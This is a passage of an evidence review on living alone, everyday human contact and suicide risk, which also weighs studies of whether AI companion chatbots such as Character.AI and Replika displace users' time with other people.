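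Pooling many cohorts gives a smaller estimate. *Assessment of the relationship between living alone and suicidal behaviors* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined eight prospective studies with 3.4 million participants and found an adjusted hazard ratio for suicide death of 1.27 (interval 1.06 to 1.48). The ratio was 1.26 for men and 1.07 for women, the latter compatible with no effect. The studies mostly compared people living alone with everyone else, including those in unhappy or crowded homes, and recorded the household only once. Both choices would pull the estimate below those from Britain and Japan. Still, the larger and more varied evidence suggests that the increase in risk is perhaps a quarter rather than a doubling.

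Luo and colleagues found a ratio of 1.45 for attempts, which appears to contradict the British result. All three studies behind it were Swedish, and their participants had depression, other common mental disorders or a stroke. The studies also relied on registers, which do not record loneliness. If loneliness explains most of the link between living alone and nonfatal self-harm, as it seemed to in Britain, we would expect a ratio like this from studies that could not adjust for it.

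The effect of living alone on suicide risk is least certain for people already at risk, for whom it matters most. Among patients with psychiatric problems, Luo and colleagues found a ratio of 1.23 with an interval from 0.80 to 1.67, so living alone might lower their risk by as much as 20% or raise it by as much as 67%. In a group with a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 a year, a ratio of 1.23 would mean about 115 more deaths per 100,000 each year.

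These studies bear on AI companionship only indirectly, because starting to use a chatbot does not change who someone lives with. A teenager who talks to one behind a closed door still has parents at home who can come in, though they may see less of him and notice less. If an adult who lives alone is seen only on evenings out or when a friend visits, and a chatbot replaces those occasions, the loss would be closer to that of moving from a shared home to living alone.

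### Noticing a change and being told

Hofmann and Wagner (2023), in *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, interviewed 15 people who had each lost a close male relative to suicide. Most of the men had changed beforehand, especially by withdrawing from others and becoming irritable, and most of the relatives had noticed that they were getting worse. The men did communicate suicidal thoughts, but mainly indirectly. This evidence is limited because bereaved people search their memories for signs, and the researchers interviewed nobody whose relative withdrew, became irritable and then recovered. Since all 15 men died, the interviews cannot show how often noticing a change prevents a suicide. They do suggest that men who already had little contact with others are vulnerable in a particular way, because only people used to seeing more of a man can notice that he has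 withdrawn.

Much larger studies have examined how often people tell someone they are suicidal. *The communication of suicidal intentions* (Belvederi Murri and Amore, 2016) pooled 36 studies of 14,601 people who had died by suicide and found that 44.5% had communicated their intent (interval 35.4 to 53.8). Belvederi Murri and Amore thought this was probably an underestimate. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, also included living people. It analysed 94 studies with more than a million participants and found that 45.9% overall had disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour to someone. Disclosure was more common among women and people with a psychiatric disorder, and the rate was higher in studies of written disclosure online than in studies of spoken disclosure.

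Disclosure was less common among people who had died than in community samples. Writing about the work in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, Hallford reported that for close to 60% of those who died, there was no documented evidence that they had told anyone. This difference does not establish that telling someone saves lives. People who are set on dying may hide it, and researchers can ask the living whom they told but must rely on what others remember or wrote down about the dead.

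Doctors often do not hear about suicidal thoughts even when they ask. Neuroscience News' *Suicide Can’t Be Predicted by Asking About Suicidal Thoughts* covered a meta-analysis from the University of New South Wales in which about 60% of people who died by suicide had denied such thoughts to medical professionals in the weeks and months before. Hallford and colleagues found that people disclosed to family members at higher rates than to friends or professionals, although they could not compare the three directly. If that ordering is right, a person who loses contact with a brother loses someone they would have been more likely to tell than a clinician.

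A statement of suicidal intent is a weak predictor of suicide, however. In the seven case–control studies that Belvederi Murri and Amore examined, people who died by suicide had about 4.7 times the odds of having communicated intent as the comparison group. If 44.5% of those who died had communicated intent, so had about 15% of the comparison group. Since suicide is rare, the great majority of people who say such things do not go on to die by suicide. A sister who hears such a statement cannot know whether suicide will follow, so the sensible response is to take it seriously every time.

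### Training people to respond and stepping in

Suicide prevention programmes have tried to strengthen this protection through gatekeeper training, in which teachers, clergy, co-workers and others who meet many people learn to recognise when someone is in danger, ask about it and refer them to care. Hawgood, Woodward and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Gatekeeper Training and Minimum Standards of Competency* that the training improves people's knowledge, skills and confidence, but that little research supports a causal link to lower suicide rates. According to *Suicidology Post Graduate Curriculum*, the gains tend to fade, and the training's own effect on suicidal behaviour is hard to isolate because many programmes combine it with other measures.

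More than 9,000 Dutch adults took an online course between October 2022 and March 2023, and their self-reported knowledge and confidence rose sharply, according to *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*. Only 1,142 of them were informal gatekeepers such as relatives and friends, while 8,040 were professionals. Training therefore reaches fairly few of the people who protect others just by being around, and higher confidence does not show that it prevents deaths.

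Gatekeepers also need somewhere to send people. In *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program*, Quinnett (2023) complains that the services to which gatekeepers refer people are often missing, understaffed or poorly trained in suicide risk. Quinnett works at the institute that provides one of the best-known gatekeeper courses and is recommending a new, more advanced one, but the point is hard to dispute. It applies equally to a flatmate who calls for help, because the usefulness of the call depends on who answers.

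Interruption is much harder to study, because an attempt that someone prevents usually leaves no record. In the best-known study, from 1978, the American researcher Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom others had stopped during a suicide attempt at a public site in California. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. If their intentions had been fixed, stopping them once would only have delayed most of the deaths. Seiden had no comparison group, and people who go where others can reach them may be more ambivalent than people who stay at home. The other 6% had died by suicide or violence, far more than is usual, so interruption did not end the danger. But the study is good evidence that suicidal crises can pass, and that someone who intervenes can give a person decades more life.

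### Letters, calls and texts

Almost all the evidence so far is observational. The main exception is a set of trials in which researchers randomly assigned people to receive brief caring messages. According to The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, the Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto began sending former patients short letters in the 1970s, with sentences such as "We hope things are going well for you". He offered no therapy in the letters and asked for no reply. Motto later said the idea came partly from letters he received during his military service.

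The main trial grew out of interviews with 3,005 people whom hospitals had treated for a depressive or suicidal state. *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (2001) describes how researchers randomly divided the 843 who had refused further care into two groups, one of which received letters. Motto and Bostrom reported in *Post-Crisis Suicide Prevention Without Therapy* that the group receiving letters had a lower suicide rate in all five years of contact. After the letters stopped, the two groups' rates converged. We would expect this pattern if the contact itself protected people, but only while it continued. Few trials in the field have measured deaths, and even fewer have found a reduction.

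Later results have been much less consistent. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, pooled six trials modelled on Motto's, with 6,218 participants. After one year, people who received the messages had made fewer suicide attempts, but the estimate for deaths was compatible with either a benefit or a harm. Penn State reviewers found some trials in which the effect faded once contact stopped, some with no effect, and some in which the contacted group harmed themselves more often.

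Healio's *Text message-based intervention shows promise for suicide prevention* (2019) describes a trial that sent caring texts to American service members. The texts did not reduce current suicidal ideation or suicide risk events at 12 months, the trial's primary outcomes. Recipients did have lower odds of having any suicidal ideation or attempting suicide during the year. These secondary results are encouraging, but a trial that measures many outcomes is more likely to find an apparent benefit by chance. A trial of caring emails to US veterans showed no benefit for attempts or psychiatric admissions, according to *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*.

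By far the largest evaluation covered veterans who had contacted a crisis line in the United States. In *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned veterans to receive nine cards over a year from either a clinician or a fellow veteran, neither of whom they knew. Who signed the cards made no difference to the share who attempted suicide within 12 months (7.6% and 7.4%). To test the effect of the cards themselves, the researchers compared 87,926 recipients with callers who had received none, mostly from before the programme began. Attempts were just as common among recipients (hazard ratio 1.02, interval 0.95 to 1.09).

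After adjustment, letter recipients were more likely to use mental health care, so the letters may have helped bring people into treatment even though they did not reduce attempts. Before adjustment, though, fewer recipients than non-recipients used outpatient mental health care (71% against 75%). The comparison was not randomised and spanned the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the evidence that the letters increased care use is weaker than the evidence on attempts.

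More intensive contact seems to work better. In a World Health Organization trial, people who received a brief intervention followed by repeated contacts died by suicide significantly less often than people in usual care, but there was no overall effect on further attempts, according to *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt*. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 randomised trials and found an odds ratio of 0.72 for another attempt (interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 15% of patients would otherwise have made another attempt, that ratio would lower the share to about 11%. When the researchers used a statistical method that allows for missing unfavourable trials, the ratio rose to 0.84 and its interval included 1 (no effect), though they considered the method unreliable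 for trials as varied as these.

Most of the interventions in that review were or included short courses of therapy, and Homan and colleagues could not give a separate estimate for letters and calls. The review is therefore stronger evidence for skilled, planned attention from another person than for simply hearing from someone. AFSP's *Effectiveness of two way caring texts vs one way caring texts* describes a trial now under way that could narrow the question by comparing usual care, texts that recipients can answer and discuss, and one-way texts. The trial enrolled 854 people aged 12 and over, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparing Suicide Prevention Interventions to Guide Follow-up Care*.

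The letters resemble human company only in that someone has remembered the person. A flatmate can also notice a change or interrupt, so if letters fail to protect someone, that does not show that a flatmate would fail too. Motto's result supports the idea that feeling remembered is protective, and the veterans' result suggests that a stranger's signature may not be enough to produce that feeling.

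### Small everyday contacts

Much incidental contact is even slighter, such as a few words with a bus driver. The psychologists Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn published two studies of such contact in 2014. In *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, they asked some customers in a coffee shop to have a friendly exchange with the barista and others to be as efficient as possible. Afterwards, the friendly customers were in a better mood and felt a stronger sense of belonging than the efficient ones. In *Social Interactions and Well-Being*, students felt happier and more connected on days when they interacted with more of their classmates than usual.

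Neither study measured suicidal thoughts, and a lift in mood after buying coffee may last only a few hours. Such conversations could matter more to someone who has no others, but nobody has shown that. Casual contact may help more by letting others notice a change than by lifting mood. A barista who has served the same man every morning for three years could notice if he stopped coming, and she might be the only person who would.

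### When other people make things worse

Other people can also add to the danger. A woman who lives with a violent partner has company every night and is less safe because of it. A cohort study that compares people living alone with everyone else counts her as having company. If she leaves, living alone may be her safest option.

People who are present and know that someone is suicidal do not always respond humanely. *Case study of posts before and after a suicide* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2015) analysed the messages on a Swedish internet forum around one person's death. Readers knew what the person intended and could have tried to stop it or get help, but nearly half of the messages beforehand encouraged the person to go through with it. About half of the messages afterwards treated the death as tragic. An anonymous forum is an extreme setting, and a single case cannot show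 how common such cruelty is. Ordinary reactions can also do harm. A boy who discloses suicidal thoughts to his father and is met with anger, or told to stop seeking attention, may well conclude that he should not mention them again. He would then have no one to listen, at least in his father, even if they spent as much time together as before.

Getting someone help carries a risk when the help is compulsory. In 2025, the economists Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied emergency psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors hospitalise people against their will much more readily than others. People are assigned to doctors largely by chance, so the comparison is close to a randomised one. Among people whom some doctors would have admitted and others would have sent home, admission nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in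 the next three months. The estimate does not apply to people in such clear danger that every doctor would admit them, to voluntary treatment, or to calling a crisis line. But a friend who rings the emergency services cannot know whether every doctor would admit the person, or which doctor will be on duty.

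## Displacement and complement, and what the internet taught about them

The second premise is that AI companions reduce the contact people have with one another. Researchers debated nearly the same claim for two decades, first about the internet and then about social media, and their results and mistakes are equally useful here.

Whether a chatbot displaces or complements human contact depends on what contact the person would have had without it, and the answer can vary from person to person. The same chatbot can draw a widow away from her neighbours and help a shy student make his first friend. Even for one user, it may replace phone calls but not Sunday lunch.

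### How a technology can reduce contact, or add to it

The simplest way a chatbot can displace human contact is by taking time. Someone who types to one from eight until nine isn't spending that hour at the pub. If this were the only effect, contact would fall roughly in proportion to the minutes of use each day, and a video game played for as long would do as much damage.

A chatbot can also do things that people used to need each other for. Suppose a man used to ring his brother whenever the car made a strange noise, and now he asks a chatbot. The question takes two minutes, so the change would barely show up in a study of how he spends his time, but his brother no longer hears his voice every couple of weeks. Evidence for this would be a fall in calls made for purposes the chatbot now serves, even among people who use it briefly, while their other calls continue. Losses like this could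 weaken the incidental safety net, since the brother would have noticed a change in him only while they were talking about the car.

Chatbots might also reduce human contact by easing loneliness. The psychologist John Cacioppo proposed that loneliness works like hunger, as an unpleasant signal that pushes people to repair their relationships. If so, something that eases loneliness without supplying a relationship would remove that push. Wendi Gardner and other psychologists use the term "social snacking" for small comforts, such as rereading old letters or looking at family photographs, that tide people over when they can't see anyone. These comforts do no harm if the person still meets people later. If chatbots replace human contact instead, users will feel less lonely after a conversation and then make fewer attempts to see people, even when they have the time. To test this, researchers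 would have to measure both loneliness and attempts to see people.

The hunger theory may not fit the loneliest people, though. Some of them expect rejection and keep away from others, and feeling a little better may make them able to phone someone.

Finally, people who get used to a chatbot may come to find their friends hard work, as happened in one experiment with flattering AI. A friend may be busy or tired, or may want to talk about her own divorce, while a chatbot replies at three in the morning and needs nothing back. To detect this effect, researchers could ask users to rate how tiring and rewarding their friends are, and count the invitations they turn down. If the ratings worsened while free time and loneliness stayed the same, comparison with the chatbot would be the most likely explanation.

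Chatbots might also increase human contact. A woman can practise telling her mother that she is leaving her job. A man who has not spoken up in years may gain confidence from putting his thoughts into words for a listener that won't laugh. A chatbot can also encourage someone to ring a friend. If practice helps, users should have more of the conversations they rehearsed, and if confidence grows, they should make new acquaintances or start contact more often. Encouragement works only if the person makes the call, so counting how often a chatbot recommends calling a friend doesn't show that it works.

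Several of these effects can occur in one person. The woman who rehearses the conversation with her mother may have stopped ringing her sister. A study that adds up her hours would report only the net change, which might be close to zero.

### An hour with a chatbot

A hypothetical man has 21 free evening hours a week. He spends 14 of them watching television alone and 7 with friends. He then starts talking to a chatbot for an hour every evening.

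| Hours a week | Before | Hour taken from television | Hour taken from friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, alone | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Friends | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The company that runs the chatbot would record seven hours a week in both cases. In one he has lost no human contact, and in the other he has lost all of it. Most real people would fall somewhere between. If *t* is the time spent with the chatbot, *d* the share of it that would otherwise have gone to other people, and *c* any contact that the chatbot prompts, then

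change in human contact = *c* − *d* × *t*.

The size of *d* for AI companions is the main unknown, but estimates exist for the internet. In *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, Wallsten (2013) used about 124,000 daily records from the American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2011. Each minute of online leisure was associated with 0.29 fewer minutes of other leisure. About half of that reduction came from television and video, and only 0.05 minutes came from socialising offline. At that rate, the man's seven hours would mean 21 fewer minutes a week with friends.

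An earlier American survey gave a far larger figure. In 2004, researchers led by the Stanford political scientist Norman Nie estimated that an hour online reduced face-to-face time with friends, co-workers and family by 23.5 minutes, according to The New York Times' *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing*. At that rate, the man would lose about two and three quarter hours of such contact a week. ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time* reported the same 23.5 minutes as a loss of family time alone.

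The two estimates count different things. Wallsten left out email, games and work online, and counted parties separately from socialising. The survey he used recorded only one main activity at a time, so if someone browsed while chatting with his wife, it would miss one of the two. Both estimates are correlations, and neither shows what someone would otherwise have done with the hour.

### Why a correlation settles so little

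In the Gallup survey of young people, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Displacement would produce that pattern, but so would lonely people seeking out AI. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 use AI companions. A survey finds that 100 of the users (50%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 800 non-users (12.5%). At least three different histories would produce these numbers.

In one scenario, the chatbots had no effect on loneliness. The town always had 200 lonely people, and half of them took up a chatbot, compared with only 100 of the 800 people who weren't lonely. In another, the chatbots did harm. One person in eight was lonely to begin with, including 25 of the 200 who became users, and using the chatbot made 75 more users lonely. In the last, the chatbots helped. The town started with 250 lonely people, and 150 of them became users, along with 50 people who weren't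 lonely. A third of the lonely users then stopped being lonely.

A more precise survey could not distinguish these towns, but surveying the same people before and after they start using a chatbot would help, as would assigning chatbots at random.

The same problem has misled researchers in practice. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a review of fifteen years of research, gives an example from the review team's own work. In a single survey, people who communicated online with someone also phoned and saw that person more. When the team analysed the same data over time, greater internet use was associated with a decline in visits to that person. Following people over time does not fully solve the problem, because losing a job, for example, can both keep someone at home online and make them miserable.

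### The internet paradox and its sequel

The best-known early study began in 1995, when a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families computers and internet access and recorded how much they used them. *Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues, reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used it heavily to communicate, which usually does people good. The team checked whether people who were already lonely or depressed went online more, and found no sign of it. The effects were small, with the average local circle shrinking from 24 people to 23.

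The team surveyed the families again in 1998. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) analysed 208 people who had completed at least two of the three surveys and found that only the increase in stress had lasted. Loneliness no longer rose with internet use, and depressive symptoms now fell with it. Either the families had learned to use the internet better or the internet had changed. Few of their friends and relatives were online in 1995, so an evening spent on email then often took them away from the people they were close to.

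The researchers also followed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. They tried to run an experiment by offering free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers, but within six months 84% of the other half were online anyway. Without a usable comparison group, they relied on correlations over time. People who used the internet more had growing local social circles (β = 0.12) and spent slightly more time face to face with friends and family (β = 0.09). Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall.

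The average results did not apply to everyone. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. People who started with more support also gained more in family communication. Kiesler and colleagues called this pattern "rich get richer" and contrasted it with social compensation, in which people with few ties would gain most. If AI companions followed the same pattern, a study of typical users could find a benefit even though people with few ties became worse off.

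Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, researchers at Stanford, thought the internet did harm social contact, and that the harm depended on when and where people were online. Their paper, *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, used time diaries, in which people record what they did and when. Internet use at home went with much less time with friends and family, especially at weekends, while use at work went with less time with colleagues. They called their theory "hydraulic" because time spent on one activity has to come out of another. The timing fits this theory, but it also fits people going online at weekends because they have nobody to see.

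Jonathan Gershuny, a British sociologist, had raised that objection to an earlier survey by Nie. His *Web-use and Net-nerds* (2002) used week-long diaries that the same British adults kept in successive years. The 116 people who started using the web between diaries went out more (39 minutes a day compared with 30) and watched less television (142 minutes compared with 157). Time visiting friends or having them round hardly changed. The diaries did not record who people were with, and many people dropped out, so these results need some caution. In a statistical model of all the diarists, more time online went with more going out and less visiting, which roughly cancelled out, but those overall estimates could be due to chance.

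Gershuny's explanation may be more useful than his numbers. He argued that a new technology tends to replace whatever met the same want. Television took time from the cinema because both offered entertainment that people could sit and watch. On this account, the web did little harm to friendship because most people didn't use it as a friend.

By the mid-2000s, teenagers were using the internet to reach their friends. Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, surveyed 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds to test two hypotheses. The displacement hypothesis was that online communication takes time from friends and so makes friendships worse. The stimulation hypothesis was that it leads to more time with friends and better friendships. Teenagers who used instant messaging more also spent more time with friends in person (β = 0.15), but public chatroom use showed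 no such association. The difference is probably due to whom they were talking to, since 91% often or always messaged friends they already had, while only 37% used chatrooms that way.

The study supports stimulation less strongly than its headline result suggests. Multiplying the coefficients along the path from messaging through time with friends and friendship quality to life satisfaction (0.15 × 0.32 × 0.16) gives an increase of about 0.008 standard deviations for a one standard deviation increase in messaging. Valkenburg and Peter also acknowledged that sociable teenagers may just message more. Still, the finding matches the Carnegie Mellon team's later work. Among 922 Americans the team surveyed from late 2000, depression fell in those who talked online with friends and family and rose in those who talked with strangers or tried to meet new people. The rise was largest among people who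 had started with more friends and support, as we would expect if talk with strangers was displacing better contact, since they had more of it to lose.

### What people did without social media

The argument started again with social media, and Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, has been a persistent sceptic of displacement. The university's *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018) describes two tests in which Hall, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing found no evidence that social media crowds out time with close friends and family. Face-to-face time has fallen steadily in the United States, Britain and Australia, but the fall began well before social media, according to the university's *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022). Anyone who compares a year before chatbots with a year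 after them will find the same decline and should not attribute all of it to AI, though AI may have contributed.

Hall and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 135 people kept diaries of their time while they either gave up social media for one to four weeks or carried on as usual. People who abstained spent the time on things such as work and cleaning the house, according to the University of Kansas' *Study reveals how we spend our time during a social media fast* (2018). Hall and Liu (2022) concluded in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* that social media most likely displaces other media, and that there is very little causal evidence that it displaces face-to-face time.

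*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues, found some displacement. The economists randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Without Facebook, people watched more television alone but also spent more time socialising with family and friends. They reported higher well-being and continued to use Facebook much less after the experiment ended. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence of displacement than any of the surveys, at least for people willing to take part.

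Allcott and colleagues contradict Hall less than it may seem, because people can spend an hour taken back from Facebook partly on television and partly with friends. Every deactivation experiment, including theirs, also measures the effect of giving up a technology after years of use, which is different from never having had it. Friendships that have lapsed do not come back in four weeks, so a short experiment may miss part of the loss.

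### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Email, messaging and Facebook connect people with each other. The harm in Pittsburgh probably faded because friends and relatives came online and people began spending their internet time with them. Wider use of AI companions will not have this effect, because a woman whose sister also starts using a chatbot is no more in touch with her than before.

Messaging is a kind of contact in which a friend may notice that the replies have become short or strange and decide to come round, whereas a chatbot conversation includes no friend who could do this. By Gershuny's argument, the danger of displacement is also greater with AI companions, because people use them for company and confiding, the same things they seek from friends. Even Facebook took some time from friends and family in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and a chatbot that offers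 conversation may take more.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI companions displace human contact. People might use them mainly when nobody else is awake, or in place of scrolling, and a chatbot, unlike a television, can urge its user to contact someone. We can't determine from the internet studies how these possibilities balance, and a deactivation experiment with AI itself is a better guide than any of those studies.

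If chatbots mostly take time from other media, as Hall and Liu think social media did, some of that time will come from messaging. A teenager who swaps an hour of texting his friends for an hour with a chatbot may see them in person as often as before. A study that counted only face-to-face time would find no displacement, although his friends would no longer get the messages in which he might have told them how he was.

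## What happens to companion users' human ties over time

Most studies of AI companions are either one-time surveys or experiments lasting days or weeks. Three teams have followed people for a year or more, so they can see whether heavier chatbot use comes before or after a change in someone's social life. Only one team asked how much time people spent with others in person, and it asked only once.

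### Loneliness and chatbot use in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Folk and Dunn's definition of social use included regular conversation, seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions, so this group is wider than people with a chatbot friend.

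Participants rated how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection. Repeated surveys can help researchers test whether loneliness drives people to chatbots or chatbots make people lonelier, though both can happen to the same person. If loneliness drives chatbot use, someone who feels isolated in January should use chatbots more by May. If chatbots make people lonelier, heavier use in January should come before greater isolation in May.

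| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling worse came before more chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| More chatbot use came before feeling worse | Yes | No significant link |

People who felt cut off from others later used chatbots more, whichever measure the researchers used. This is the better-supported half of the result, and it means that some of the loneliness among companion users began before they used a chatbot.

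Whether the evidence shows that chatbots deepen loneliness depends on the measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the disagreement between measures of isolation and social connection to how easily each changes. Feelings of isolation come and go, whereas social connection is closer to a settled view of oneself, which Dunn would not expect a chatbot to reshape. A woman might feel cut off for months and still think of herself as someone with good friends.

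If people's scores on the broader measure barely change between surveys, a small effect of chatbot use would go undetected. The scores did tend to fall in the months after a breakup, however. If chatbot use also lowers them, its effect over four months is probably much smaller than that of a breakup. The findings could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution, and testing two measures in two directions gives four opportunities to find an effect.

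They also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, and found that these did not lead to more chatbot use. This makes it less likely that an event such as a breakup caused both the isolation and the chatbot use. A list of events would miss slower changes, such as a friendship cooling or depression setting in.

Neither measure counts contact, which can fall without anyone feeling lonelier. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about the second premise, and Dunn says the effect on severely lonely people remains unknown.

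### Time with other people among Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked users of Character.AI about time with other people. On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, partners, mentors or therapists. The researchers recruited 1,182 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

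The score for intensity of chatbot use combined seven questions, including ones on daily time, how many chatbots participants could talk to about private matters, and how sorry they would be to lose them. The well-being score combined six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. Human contact was measured with one question, on how much time a day participants had spent in person with friends, family, classmates, co-workers or others in the past week, with six possible answers from under 10 minutes to over three hours.

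Companion use tended to deepen. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later (β = 0.32) and confiding in it more (β = 0.28), after controlling for initial levels of each. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 173 had described them in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did in the second. However, about a quarter of those who answered both surveys had stopped using chatbots by the second.

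The displacement result combines two associations. People one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person (interval −0.27 to −0.08). People one standard deviation above average in time with others scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on well-being (interval 0.08 to 0.21), allowing for their well-being a year earlier. The loss of well-being that goes with heavier use by way of less company is the product:

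−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

The published figures imply that well-being scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, so the loss is very small, about 0.03 points. Marking one of the six questions a single point lower would reduce a participant's score by 0.17 points, about five times as much. The result was similar when the researchers replaced intensity with companionship use or with confiding.

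Lower in-person interaction accounts for less than a third of the link between companion use and lower well-being in Zhang and colleagues' data, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The total coefficient is about −0.08, of which −0.06 does not run through time with others. The −0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that does not show that it is zero. When the researchers excluded the 108 people who had quit, it grew to −0.11 and became significant, and lower in-person interaction accounted for only about a sixth of the total.

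For the second premise, the −0.17 for time in person matters more than the −0.02, because friends and relatives can notice a change in someone or interrupt a crisis whether or not their company improves a well-being score. If answers about time in person varied about as much as answers about time with chatbots, which used the same scale, 0.17 standard deviations would be roughly a quarter of a step, or about 15 minutes a day near the middle of the scale, where a step is about an hour. An average can also hide larger losses in a minority. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that the same group's earlier work raised particular concern about vulnerable users.

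All this assumes that the chatbots caused the lower contact, and the study can't establish that. The researchers asked about time in person only in the follow-up survey. If heavy users spent one hour a day with other people at that point and light users spent two, the survey couldn't show whether the heavy users had dropped from two hours over the past year or had also spent one hour a year earlier. An event such as losing a job could also have caused both the heavier use and the lower contact, a problem that the internet studies shared.

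As one check on their results, the researchers simulated chatbot use during the year between surveys, because use at follow-up might misrepresent it. They mixed each person's first and second scores and added random error. Heavier use went with lower well-being in every version, but the link was strongest for use reported in the same survey as the well-being, and it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. Either a short-lived effect of chatbots or unhappy people turning to chatbots would produce that pattern. The simulation also can't make up for the missing first measurement of time in person.

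A more obvious weakness is that 63% of the original participants did not return. The researchers could not contact about 700 of these 743 people because they were no longer active on Prolific. Still, those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start, reported lower well-being, and were more often single (52%, against 41% of the original sample). The heaviest users, for whom displacement is the greatest worry, were the most likely to be missing.

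To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, then included a term based on that estimate in their models. This method, called a Heckman correction, can adjust for differences recorded in the first survey, but it can adjust for unrecorded ones only under strong assumptions. If the people who left Prolific had found new jobs and busier social lives, their answers from a year earlier wouldn't show it. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from factors they didn't observe.

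### Replika users' posts before and after

People were talking to each other less before chatbots arrived. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed 22 studies in which over 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short samples of their day. The average number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, according to the Association for Psychological Science. To separate this trend from any effect of AI, researchers can compare companion users with similar non-users.

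In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They analysed everything these people had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika community. Many may have been using Replika for some time before that first post.

The researchers compared Replika users with people who posted in communities about ChatGPT and similar assistants, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but never about AI assistants. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often the person posted, the words they used and how much distress their posts expressed beforehand. They then compared 1,984 Replika users with people whose estimated likelihood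 was similar.

They then subtracted the change in each matched group from the change among Replika users. If the share of posts about loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a matched group, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points. Software trained on posts from online support communities flagged signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal ideation. The table shows the extra change among Replika users, measured as a percentage of posts for these three signs and as a percentage of words for relationship language. All the figures are statistically significant.

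| | Compared with ChatGPT and similar | Compared with voice assistants | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language about relationships | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |
| Signs of loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Signs of depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Signs of suicidal ideation | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Yuan and colleagues count the rise in relationship language as a gain, but someone who calls a Replika "she" or a close friend is also using relationship language, so the rise doesn't necessarily reflect more human contact. Replika users' expressions of grief also became more intense relative to both groups who posted about AI assistants, but not relative to people who posted about neither. The researchers suggest that a companion can help people put painful feelings into words, which may be true.

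The losses look more serious. Replika users' posts showed signs of suicidal ideation 28% to 52% more often than those of the matched groups. The software that flagged these posts recognises wording and cannot diagnose anyone. It was about 90% accurate in tests, so, as with OpenAI's estimate, many of its flags will be false alarms. These errors would largely cancel out in the subtraction if they were equally common in every group, but not if they became more common when someone joined a Replika community, where people often discuss how lonely they are or used to be. Some of the distress may also concern Replika itself. The researchers selected users from posts that began in January 2023, and the following month Replika's maker abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play, which upset many users.

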